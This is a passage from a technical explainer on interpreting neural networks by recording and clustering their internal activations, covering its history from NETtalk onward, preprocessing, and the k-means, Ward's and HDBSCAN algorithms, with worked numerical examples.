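# Explaining a trained neural network by recording and clustering its internal activations

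## What it means to record and cluster a network's activations

Activation clustering is a method for explaining a trained neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through several rounds of arithmetic. Each round produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these lists for many inputs, use an algorithm to group similar lists, and look at what the inputs in each group have in common. They hope the groups match distinctions that the network's output depends on. The explanation is post-hoc, meaning that researchers construct it after training, without changing the network.

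Anyone who can run the network can print its activations, which are several thousand numbers. These numbers have no labels, because training, rather than a programmer, determined what they represent.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

A network consists of layers, its successive stages of computation, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small formula. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. In the notation of Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), the sum for neuron j is

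z_j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk · a_k

where a_k is the output of neuron k in the previous layer, w_jk the weight on it and b_j the bias. A common choice for the fixed function is max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The layers between input and output go by the name of hidden or intermediate layers. List the outputs of all the neurons in one layer, in order, and you have that layer's activation for that input: a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

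Suppose a network takes two inputs from a picture of a house number, the brightness of the digit and the brightness of the background, each from 0 to 10. It has one hidden layer of two neurons. Neuron 1 computes max(0, digit − background) and neuron 2 computes max(0, background − digit). The output neuron adds the two, which gives the contrast between the digit and the background.

| Picture | Input (digit, background) | Hidden activation | Output |
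|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 5) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| B | (5, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| C | (10, 5) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| D | (5, 9) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| E | (1, 6) | (0, 5) | 5 |

As inputs, A is equally far from B and D (about 5.7). In the hidden layer, A and B coincide, while D is still 5.7 away. Any reasonable clustering algorithm would put A, B and C in one cluster and D and E in another.

Closeness in the hidden layer matters because the output neuron receives only the pair (4, 0). It doesn't receive the 9 and the 5 that distinguished A from B, so the network cannot give A and B different outputs. Rauber and colleagues state the general rule that a layer's activation depends only on the learned parameters and the previous layer's activation. If two inputs have identical activations at some layer of such a network, everything after that layer is identical too.

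The argument is weaker for activations that are similar but not identical. A and C are 1 apart, and their outputs differ by only 1. But if training had given the output neuron a weight of 100 on neuron 1, the same two activations would produce outputs of 400 and 500. A clustering algorithm measures distances between activations and doesn't account for which differences the later weights will magnify. Interpreting a cluster therefore requires assuming that later layers treat its members similarly, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) acknowledge in *Cluster Paths*. Their method records which cluster an input falls into at each of several layers. They hypothesize that inputs with the same sequence of clusters pass through the same intermediate concepts, and they describe the resulting evidence as statistical correlation rather than a causal guarantee.

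### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has its own vector, and each layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's initial vector, called its embedding, and the outputs of all the layers so far. If a token starts as (1, 0, 2), one layer adds (0, 3, 0) and the next adds (−1, 0, 1), the residual stream at that point is (0, 3, 3). In real models, this vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers usually record the residual stream because all the layers pass information to one another through it.

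A text of twenty tokens yields twenty vectors at each depth, so clustering groups tokens in their contexts rather than whole texts. Attention, one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer, copies information from one token's stream into another's, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The guarantee from the small network now holds only for the full set of streams at a given depth, which determines everything that follows, and not for one vector alone. Two texts can have the same residual stream at one token and still differ at that token later, when another attention layer brings in information from other tokens where the texts differ.

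### Five steps, three claims

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Record. Run the trained network on a collection of inputs and save the activations at one or more layers.
2. Group. Give the saved activations to a clustering algorithm, which puts together those that lie close by some measure of distance. The most common one, k-means, divides them among K clusters, each with a centroid, the average of its members.
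3. Name. Look at the inputs behind each cluster and propose a concept, a property that they share.
4. Test against the output. Find out whether knowing an input's cluster helps to predict what the network does with it, and whether shifting the activation toward another cluster changes what the network does.
5. Check for artefacts. Find out whether the same clusters would have appeared anyway, because of the data, the averaging or the algorithm, whatever the network had learned.

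People often stop after naming, which is the satisfying part. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, divide the work into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. They treat every description as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. A cluster's name has exactly that standing. (It may also be one name too few. An activation can carry several properties at once, a difficulty that motivates sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of several learned directions.)

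An analysis of this kind can lead to three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before. The weakest is that the network represents certain inputs similarly. The distances between the hidden-layer activations for pictures A, B and C are enough to show this.

The next step is to claim that these inputs share some property P. Two properties fit the table equally well. In A, B and C, but not in D and E, the digit is lighter than the background, and the background is dark (5 or less). A new picture can decide between them. One with digit 9 and background 7 has the activation (2, 0), which groups it with A, B and C even though its background is bright, so "dark background" is the wrong name for the cluster. The second property was easy to find because there are only five pictures, with two numbers each. Photographs in any cluster have a great many properties in common, and the first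 one a person notices may not be the right one.

The strongest claim, that the network uses P, is false here. If we replace A's activation (4, 0) with (0, 4), as if the digit had been the darker of the two, the output stays at 4. The output does not depend on whether a digit is light or dark, even though the two clusters separate light digits from dark ones perfectly.

Philosophers who write about representation also distinguish between carrying information and using it. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the least restrictive sense of the word, in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not the state affects behaviour. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. The information criterion requires a pattern of activations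 to carry information about a property, and the use criterion requires the system to use that information to perform its task. The hidden layer of the small network meets the information criterion for "lighter digit" but fails the use criterion.

Rauber and colleagues trained an image network on photographs of house numbers and plotted the activations of its last hidden layer in two dimensions. Each of the ten digits appeared as two separate clumps, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They guessed that this variation made classification harder, so they converted the images to pictures of edges, which removed the difference, and trained again. Accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points for that network and by 3.96 for a simpler, less accurate one. This supports their interpretation of the clumps, but it is weaker evidence that the original network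 used the difference to classify digits, because the improved networks were new ones trained on different images, and the researchers had not changed the original network's activations.

### From NETtalk to image networks

The method is nearly as old as the training of networks with hidden layers. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, which converts spelling into speech sounds. The network has 203 input units that encode a window of seven letters, a hidden layer of 80 units, and 26 output units that describe the sound of the middle letter. They trained it to 95% accuracy on the thousand most common English words. To find out what the hidden layer had learned to encode, they averaged its activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They then applied hierarchical clustering,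 which repeatedly merges the closest groups into a tree. The top split separated vowels from consonants completely. Below it, the vowels divided mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound.

They repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights had nothing in common, but the trees showed the same hierarchies, differing only in details. This is still a good reason to look at whole activations.

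NETtalk's output units encoded articulatory features, such as where in the mouth a sound is made, and that alone might have pushed similar sounds together in the hidden layer. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) used a version of the network with a single output unit per sound, which removes that explanation. Rosenberg clustered the average activations for 48 sounds. Vowels and consonants separated again, with two exceptions, and the vowels now fell into order by the position and height of the tongue. He checked this against the network's behaviour and found that it tended to mistake vowels for neighbouring vowels, although the statistical fit narrowly missed significance.

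Rosenberg then asked why a network that has only ever processed letters should arrange vowels by tongue position. He went back to the dictionary and counted how often each of ten vowels is spelled with each letter. The counts alone reproduced tongue position about as well as the hidden layer had (a correlation of 0.95, against 0.96), and tongue height less well (0.79, against 0.96). The exact figures deserve little weight, because fitting three or four factors to only ten vowels easily produces high correlations. Still, much of the "articulatory" structure was already present in English spelling. He did not alter any activations to see whether the output would follow, but he did check for artefacts, and that check changed how his result should be interpreted.

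*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) applied the same analysis to word order. Elman trained a recurrent network, which receives its previous hidden activation along with each new input, to predict the next word in 10,000 two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. Each word's code was a single 1 among zeros, so no two words resembled each other at the input. He then froze the weights, ran the sentences through once more and saved about 27,000 hidden activations of 150 numbers each. He averaged the activations for each word and clustered the averages, which produced a tree with verbs on one side and nouns on the other. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns split into humans and animals.

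In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts could group nouns together even in a network that had learned nothing. The hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words. Elman then clustered all the individual activations without averaging. The upper levels of the tree were the same, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. This shows that averaging did not create the groups, but checking whether they depend on learning would require the same analysis on an untrained network.

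In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Because the network had never been trained on "zog", the word's position could only come from the words before it, which is the dependence Plate had described. Elman, however, read the result as the network inferring a word's kind from its context.

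Rauber and colleagues later ran the comparison with an untrained network on images of handwritten digits. They measured what share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the two-dimensional map belonged to the same digit. The figure was 89% for the raw images, 84% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network, and 98% for that layer after training. Training improved the grouping, but most of it was already there before training.

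By then image networks had become the main subject. In *Unsupervised clustering based understanding of CNN*, Girish, Singh and Ralescu (2019) clustered activations layer by layer in convolutional networks, which are image networks whose neurons each respond to a small window of the picture. They had in mind users in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, who distrust a classifier they cannot follow. Liu and Arık (2020) used clusters from any chosen subset of layers to build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network. Their user studies found that it could raise people's trust in predictions. Trust is a poor measure of an explanation, though, because a plausible but wrong one can raise it too.

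*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) applies k-means at intermediate layers and at the final one. It reports that centroids can replace the classifier's weight vectors without loss of performance, so the clusters preserve the information needed for classification, at least at the final layer.

### Grouping inputs and grouping neurons

The saved activations form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Activation clustering compares the rows to find inputs that produce similar activations. "Clustering a network" can also mean comparing the columns to find neurons that behave alike across inputs.

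Clustering inputs and clustering neurons can give quite different results. In the small network, the rows for A and D are far apart. The columns are (4, 4, 5, 0, 0) for neuron 1 and (0, 0, 0, 4, 5) for neuron 2, with a correlation of about −0.98. Rauber and colleagues define the dissimilarity of two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. By that measure, these two are only 0.02 apart and nearly interchangeable, because each outputs zero when the other is active. Rauber and colleagues mapped both inputs and neurons, and their maps show that groups of neurons can be informative. The neurons that best distinguish the digit 8 were scattered before training but close together afterwards. In language models, *NEAT* (2025) groups neurons by how strongly each responds to the vector for a given concept, partly to test whether intervening on a whole group works better than intervening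 on single neurons.

Rows have some advantages over columns for explaining what a network does with its inputs. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units with matching functions across their differently initialized networks, although the trees of activations matched. In a transformer's residual stream, the individual columns are close to arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation changes every column of the table but preserves the straight-line distances between rows, and therefore any clusters based on those distances.

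## Recording activations and preparing them for comparison

Recording takes a few lines of code. Libraries such as PyTorch let a programmer attach a hook to any layer of a network. A hook is a function that the library calls whenever the layer runs, passing it the layer's input and output. To record activations, the hook copies the output into a list:

```
saved = []

function keep(layer, input, output):
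    saved.append(copy(output))

hook = model.layers[16].attach(keep)
for text in texts:
    model.run(text)
hook.remove()
```

Copying activations doesn't affect what the network computes. A hook can also change a layer's output before the next layer receives it, and researchers use this to test whether a cluster matters. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value, and the model then completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

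Writing hooks by hand is tedious because every model names its layers differently, so most people use a tool. NNsight (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues) exposes the inputs and outputs of every component of a PyTorch model. With one extra setting, it runs the same code on NDIF, a shared service that hosts large models. TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models, and its `run_with_cache` function returns a model's output and activations together. Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes uniform hook points for embeddings, attention, normalisation, whole blocks and MLPs (the other kind of transformer layer besides attention). The toolkit *NeuroX* (2018) began as a way to rank individual neurons. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to extract activations because it can merge the vectors for pieces of a word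 into one vector for the whole word, and whole words are easier to read when naming clusters.

All of these tools need the model's weights, or a host who has the weights and allows internal access. Commercial interfaces return a model's output but not its intermediate activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. Outsiders can therefore cluster the activations of an open-weight model but not those of a closed one, unless its developer gives them access. Size is an obstacle even with open weights, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to run.

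### Which layer

The best layer to record depends on what the clusters should explain. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, record the last layer, citing earlier evidence that its activations align most closely with the task. But clusters so close to the output may do little more than repeat it. For example, a last-layer cluster of positive film reviews adds little to a sentiment classifier's label "positive". Earlier layers may show which distinctions the network made before reaching that label.

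*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations, to measure how much information about words is available at different depths. In GPT-2 Small, linear probes for inflection (such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense) were 91% to 97% accurate at all five depths reported. Accuracy for the dictionary form, which "ran" and "running" share, fell from 84% at the embedding to 53% at the last layer. I expect early clusters to follow individual words more closely than late ones, but the fall is weak evidence for this, because probes can memorise and these were only 10 to 17 percentage points more accurate than probes trained on a control task.

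Garg and colleagues work with a pair of layers, such as layers 8 and 12 of the 12-layer model BERT. The residual stream carries much of the same information through neighbouring layers, so a single layer doesn't show what changed between them. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) record the residual stream after every block, in models with 12 to 64 blocks. They therefore don't have to choose which layers to record, but they have many more activations to store and clusters to read.

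### Tokens, sentences and whole turns

Keeping one vector per token preserves the most detail and suits questions about words. For questions about a prediction, one token's vector may be enough. In BERT-style classifiers, Yu and colleagues use the classification token, a special marker whose vector feeds the classifier. In models that generate text from left to right, they use the last token, because the model computes the next word from that position and attention lets that position draw on all earlier tokens.

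Another option is to average over a sentence or a longer passage. If a passage T has |T| tokens with vectors x_t, its average is

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ_t x_t

Averaging activation vectors across tokens loses information. Two tokens with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same average as two tokens that both have the vector (2, 2). Averaging also gives every token equal weight, although some tokens' vectors contain more information than others. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that the vector at a full stop contains a summary of the sentence before it, and that models gather information about a name at its last token.

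They still average over whole turns, where a turn is one message in a conversation between a person and an AI assistant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarised the work in June, explains that this is practical because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or particular words. Properties such as topic, tone or persona extend over many tokens, so they survive averaging, while details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out.

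Der and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged over each turn, and another on activations from single tokens. One test case was the incorrect answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" (the correct number is 88). The strongest turn-averaged features included ones for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong.

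They then had a language model judge the features on 2,000 turns. Given a list of one turn's features, the judge picked that turn out of ten 95% of the time with per-token features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. When asked which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features to the same per-token features about 80% of the time. So averages suit questions about the kind of message, while tokens are better for finding exactly what it contains. The experiment compared autoencoders rather than clusters, but averaging happens before either method and discards the same details.

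They also found that the autoencoder trained on averages had a normalised error of 1.8 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from rebuilding every activation as all zeros. Averages and single tokens occupy different regions of the activation space, so it's risky to assign an averaged vector to clusters made from single tokens.

Images present a similar choice. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and gives each one a vector, and a convolutional network outputs a grid of vectors. Clustering these vectors separately may group wheels or patches of fur from many pictures, while pooling them into one vector per picture before clustering groups whole scenes. A patch's vector doesn't always describe that patch, so patches of empty sky may be grouped for reasons that have little to do with sky. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that very large activations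 in vision transformers often belong to background patches, where they help organise information about the whole image.

### Which inputs, and how many

Clusters can only reflect the inputs run through the network. Film reviews won't produce a cluster for legal language, however well the network distinguishes it. If a network behaves oddly only after a certain phrase, the data must include that phrase for the clusters to reflect the behaviour. The corpus also influences what people name the clusters. Yu and colleagues use film reviews, online comments labelled for toxicity, and news articles because they want to explain classifications of those texts. Specht and colleagues want to compare whole models, so they use 5,000 general sentences from Wikipedia.

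Most projects then discard some of the tokens. Yu and colleagues drop tokens that occur fewer than five times and keep 20 random occurrences of each of the rest, except for classification tokens, which they keep in full. The cap stops words like "the" from filling the table, but it also means that a cluster's size no longer reflects how common its members are in the text. The lower limit removes rare words, including unusual insults that might matter a good deal to a toxicity classifier.

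Specht and colleagues keep 100,000 token positions, chosen by reservoir sampling, which preserves the natural frequencies on average. The program saves the first 100,000 positions, then accepts the i-th position with probability 100,000/i, replacing a randomly chosen saved one. Every position has the same chance of being in the final sample, and the program never holds more than 100,000 vectors per layer or requires the corpus length in advance. They sample the same positions at every layer, so a given row of the table refers to the same token throughout the network.

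Storage is the main reason for sampling. Suppose we save 100 million activations of 4,096 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number:

100,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 819 GB

That is for one layer, and 32 layers would take about 26 terabytes. A sample of 100,000 activations of the same size takes 0.8 GB per layer. Averaging the activations within each turn of a conversation also saves space. The conversations that Der and colleagues used contain 266 million tokens and 1.58 million turns. At 3,584 numbers per activation and 2 bytes per number, storing one activation per token would take 1.9 terabytes, compared with 11 GB for one average per turn.

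### Why raw distances mislead

With the activations saved, it's tempting to start clustering at once. The trouble is that a few very large coordinates can determine nearly all the distances. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For u = (100, 1, 0) and v = (100, 0, 1), it is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, it is 0.

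Straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which k-means uses, does not have this problem. The distance between u and v is 1.41 with or without the first coordinate, because both vectors have the same value there. But a large coordinate that varies from input to input dominates straight-line distance as well.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found both problems in the language models of the time. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributed. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, the average similarity between random pairs of tokens was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average. When they removed the largest contributor from the next-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarities between the same pairs explained less than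 5% of the variance in the old ones. Any clusters based on the original similarities would, in effect, have grouped tokens by a single coordinate. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

The problem persists in some newer models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares how models represent negation in four languages. For each language, it uses a direction that separates negated sentences from affirmative ones. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, one coordinate of these directions was about 2,000 times as large as the median coordinate. The average cosine similarity between languages was 0.960 with that coordinate and 0.643 without it. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, removing the largest coordinate instead raised the similarity, from 0.540 to 0.642. Removing it made almost no difference in the Qwen and Llama models. Because the effect varies,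 each model is worth checking separately.

Recent papers call these extreme values massive activations. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they typically emerge in the early layers of transformers and persist through the residual stream, so recording a somewhat later layer doesn't avoid them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, a token with a massive activation has nearly the same direction whatever the input. Such tokens should form a tight cluster unrelated to what the texts are about.

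To test whether the network depends on these coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect, while in BERT the mismatch was less pronounced. In the Gemma models, zeroing the large coordinate changed the success rate of switching negation on or off by less than one percentage point on average. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models built with a separate, protected channel for the answer, to test whether massive activations are merely a by-product of an overloaded residual stream. The massive activations reappeared in the new channel, which suggests that they do have some function. I don't think these findings conflict, because a coordinate can be useful to the network and still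 be a poor guide to which inputs the network treats alike, especially if its value depends mostly on position or punctuation.

### Four remedies

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all coordinates vary equally. Length normalisation divides each vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, and one can then remove the top few.

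We can compare them by adding two more activations to the example, w = (0, 1, 0) and x = (0, 0, 1). Suppose we care about the distinction in the last two coordinates, so that u belongs with w, and v with x. Only u and v have a large first coordinate.

| Treatment | Distance from u to v | Distance from u to w | Closer to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 100 | v |
| Centring | 1.41 | 100 | v |
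| Length normalisation | 0.01 | 1.41 | v |
| Standardising | 2.83 | 2 | w |
| Removing the top principal component | 1.41 | 0 | w |

Length normalisation does not solve the problem, because the large coordinate determines the direction of u and v as well as their length. Centring subtracts the average from every point, which leaves the straight-line distances between points unchanged. It helps cosine similarity when the large coordinate is nearly constant, because the subtraction then removes most of that coordinate. *ReSAE* (2026) centres the first of its selected layers before training sparse autoencoders.

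Timkey and van Schijndel tested similar remedies on real models by checking how well the similarities between words matched people's ratings. Standardising worked best, improving agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a great deal. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each number with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. Earlier studies had found that the last layers represented word meaning poorly, but after standardising, those layers did about as well as the middle ones. Agreement with people is an imperfect test here, because the goal is to find the network's groupings, which may differ from people's.

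Standardising gives every coordinate the same influence, including those that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. The resulting distances also depend on the choice of axes, which is close to arbitrary in a residual stream, whereas the other three treatments would give the same distances after a rotation of the whole space. Standardising probably works so well in practice because the extreme values tend to occupy single, fixed coordinates.

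Length normalisation is still common because many researchers expect a vector's direction to encode its meaning. Specht and colleagues normalise before clustering. Garg and colleagues do so in one variant of their method, then multiply each centroid by the average length of its members, which restores information about length.

Any averages and standard deviations used to preprocess the activations have to come from the recorded sample and stay fixed afterwards, because a new activation is comparable with the existing clusters only if it has been transformed in the same way.

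People also use PCA to save memory and time, keeping only the top components and discarding the rest. If one coordinate dominates the variance, this preserves the part they would have wanted to remove, so it is safer to deal with the large coordinates first and compress afterwards. Specht and colleagues compress their normalised activations to 50 numbers with UMAP, a nonlinear method that is designed to keep nearby points together but can distort the distances between groups.

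## Choosing a clustering algorithm and the number of clusters

Clustering algorithms use different definitions of a cluster, so they can produce quite different groups from the same activations. Most also require the researcher to choose the number of clusters, K, before knowing how many there are.

### k-means

k-means takes a set of vectors and a value of K. It returns K centroids and assigns every vector to one of them. Its aim is to minimise the sum of squared errors:

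SSE = Σ_x min_c ‖x − c‖²

The k-means objective sums the squared straight-line distance from each activation x to its nearest centroid c. The standard procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its cluster. Suppose we split six activations, (0,0), (0,2), (2,0), (8,8), (8,10) and (10,8), into K = 2 clusters, starting from poorly chosen centroids at (0,0) and (0,2).

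1. Assign each point to its nearest centroid. (0,0) and (2,0) go to the first centroid and the other four points to the second. The SSE is 368.
2. Move each centroid to the average of its points, giving (1,0) and (6.5,7). The SSE falls to 97.
3. Assign again. (0,2) is now closer to (1,0) and changes cluster. The SSE is 34.75.
4. Average again. The centroids are now (0.67,0.67) and (8.67,8.67), and the SSE is 10.67.
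5. Assign once more. Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops.

A single cluster containing all six points would have an SSE of 202.67.

Neither step can increase the SSE, and there are finitely many ways to divide the points, so the algorithm always stops, though not always at the division with the lowest SSE. With K = 3 and starting centroids at (0,0), (1,1) and (8,8), it leaves (0,0) by itself and pairs (0,2) with (2,0), for an SSE of 9.33. Pairing (0,0) with (0,2) would give 7.33, but the algorithm doesn't reach that division from these starting centroids. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every data set.

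The usual remedy is to choose better starting centroids. k-means++ picks a random data point as the first centroid, then picks each new one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centroid. If the first pick is (0,0), the other points have squared distances of 4, 4, 128, 164 and 164, so the next pick has a 98% chance of falling in the far group. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++* (Reddy, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the expected SSE of the starting centroids is exactly 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) + 2 times the minimum from K = 19 onwards, or about 15 times for K = 400. For K = 10, the worst-case factor is 7.9. Repeating the procedure helps. Each run has at least a 50% chance of staying within twice the worst-case factor, so the best of ten runs has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit.

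k-means works best when clusters are round and equally wide, as Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, explains. The SSE treats all directions and all clusters alike, so the boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centroids. Suppose one group is spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line and another sits tightly around 12. Their centroids are 5 and 12, so the boundary is at 8.5, and k-means assigns the top of the wide group to the narrow one. (Some mixture models, such as mixtures of factor analyzers, instead fit a separate shape to each cluster.)

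k-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, because splitting a large group often reduces the SSE more than giving a small group its own centroid. This suits language poorly, since a few words account for most of any text. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) tested several algorithms on finding the words of three languages without labels. Methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the vocabulary better than k-means, but they scaled poorly.

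The main strength of k-means is that it scales well. The work grows in proportion to N × K × d × i, for N activations of d numbers each, K clusters and i rounds. For 100,000 activations of 4,096 numbers and 400 clusters, one round takes about 160 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in about a second.

### Ward's method

Agglomerative clustering is the bottom-up merging that Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied to NETtalk. Every activation starts in a cluster of its own, and at each step Ward's criterion chooses the merge that increases the SSE least. For clusters A and B, with centroids μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

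ΔSSE = (|A| · |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

On the six points, it first merges (0,0) with (0,2) and (8,8) with (8,10), and each merge raises the SSE by 2. Then (2,0) and (10,8) join their neighbours, each raising the SSE by 3.33. The last merge, between the two groups of three, raises it by 192. These increases add up to 202.67, the SSE when all six points are in one cluster.

Agglomerative clustering produces a tree, which a researcher can cut at any height to get any number of clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) stops merging when K clusters remain, while *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) uses a distance threshold, so the number of clusters depends on the data. Whether agglomerative clustering favours a particular cluster shape depends on the merging rule, although *To Word Senses and Beyond* describes it as making no assumption about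 shape. Ward's criterion minimises the same SSE as k-means, so it also favours compact clusters. Agglomerative clustering never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

The tree itself can be informative. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied Ward's method to a language model's activations for words in news articles. One cluster contained decimals used as percentages, and the cluster beside it in the tree contained decimals used for amounts of money. Merging the two gives the broader group of decimals.

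The method is computationally demanding because it compares every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that is about 20 billion pairs, which Dalvi and colleagues estimate would need about 400 GB of memory. They reduced 5 million tokens to about 210,000 by removing function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. The algorithm's computational demands therefore affected which words could appear in the clusters.

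In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) compared clustering algorithms to get past this limit. k-means was much more efficient and maintained the quality of the clusters, so they could study larger models and whole phrases.

### HDBSCAN

Both k-means and Ward's method assign every activation to a cluster, however unusual it is. If we add a seventh point, (20,0), the best two-cluster solution puts it in the upper group and moves that group's centroid from (8.67,8.67) to (11.5,6.5). HDBSCAN can leave such a point out of the clusters and label it as noise. It takes the vectors, a minimum cluster size and a number of neighbours k. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the procedure.

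1. Find each point's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones.
2. Replace the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points further away from everything else.
3. Link the points into a tree, closest first, using the new distances.
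4. Go through the tree from the top, lowering the distance at which points count as linked. If a branch that breaks off has fewer points than the minimum cluster size, treat it as points dropping out and not as a new cluster.
5. Give each cluster a stability score. Every point in it contributes 1/(distance at which the point leaves) − 1/(distance at which the cluster forms). Keep the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total.

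With the seven points, k = 2 and a minimum size of 3, the point (20,0) drops out when the distance threshold falls to 14.4. The other six points split into two groups of three at a threshold of 10, and both groups stay intact until it reaches 2.83. Each group's stability is 3 × (1/2.83 − 1/10), or about 0.76. The two stabilities sum to 1.52, compared with 0.67 for a single cluster of all seven points, so HDBSCAN returns the two groups and leaves (20,0) unassigned.

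HDBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, including long curves, provided that emptier space separates them. Where activations vary continuously, without gaps, it may leave a large share of them unassigned. McInnes and Healy's improved version takes time roughly proportional to N log N on many data sets, where N is the number of points. They compared it with the original on data with 2 and 50 dimensions, but the search trees that make it faster generally help less with thousands of dimensions.

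Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, rejected k-means for image networks because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has learned. They used HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five and kept the smallest clusters, at the tips of its cluster tree, rather than the most stable ones, because the coarser clusters were hard to understand from their images. In most layers, the number of clusters grew as they added images. HDBSCAN doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of clusters directly, but that number still depends on the settings and the amount of data.

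### Vector quantisation with a learned codebook

Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list of K vectors, called a codebook. The centroids of k-means already are a codebook. Newer methods also train two small networks along with it: an encoder, which transforms each activation before the lookup, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation from the chosen entry. Training minimises

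L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z − e‖²

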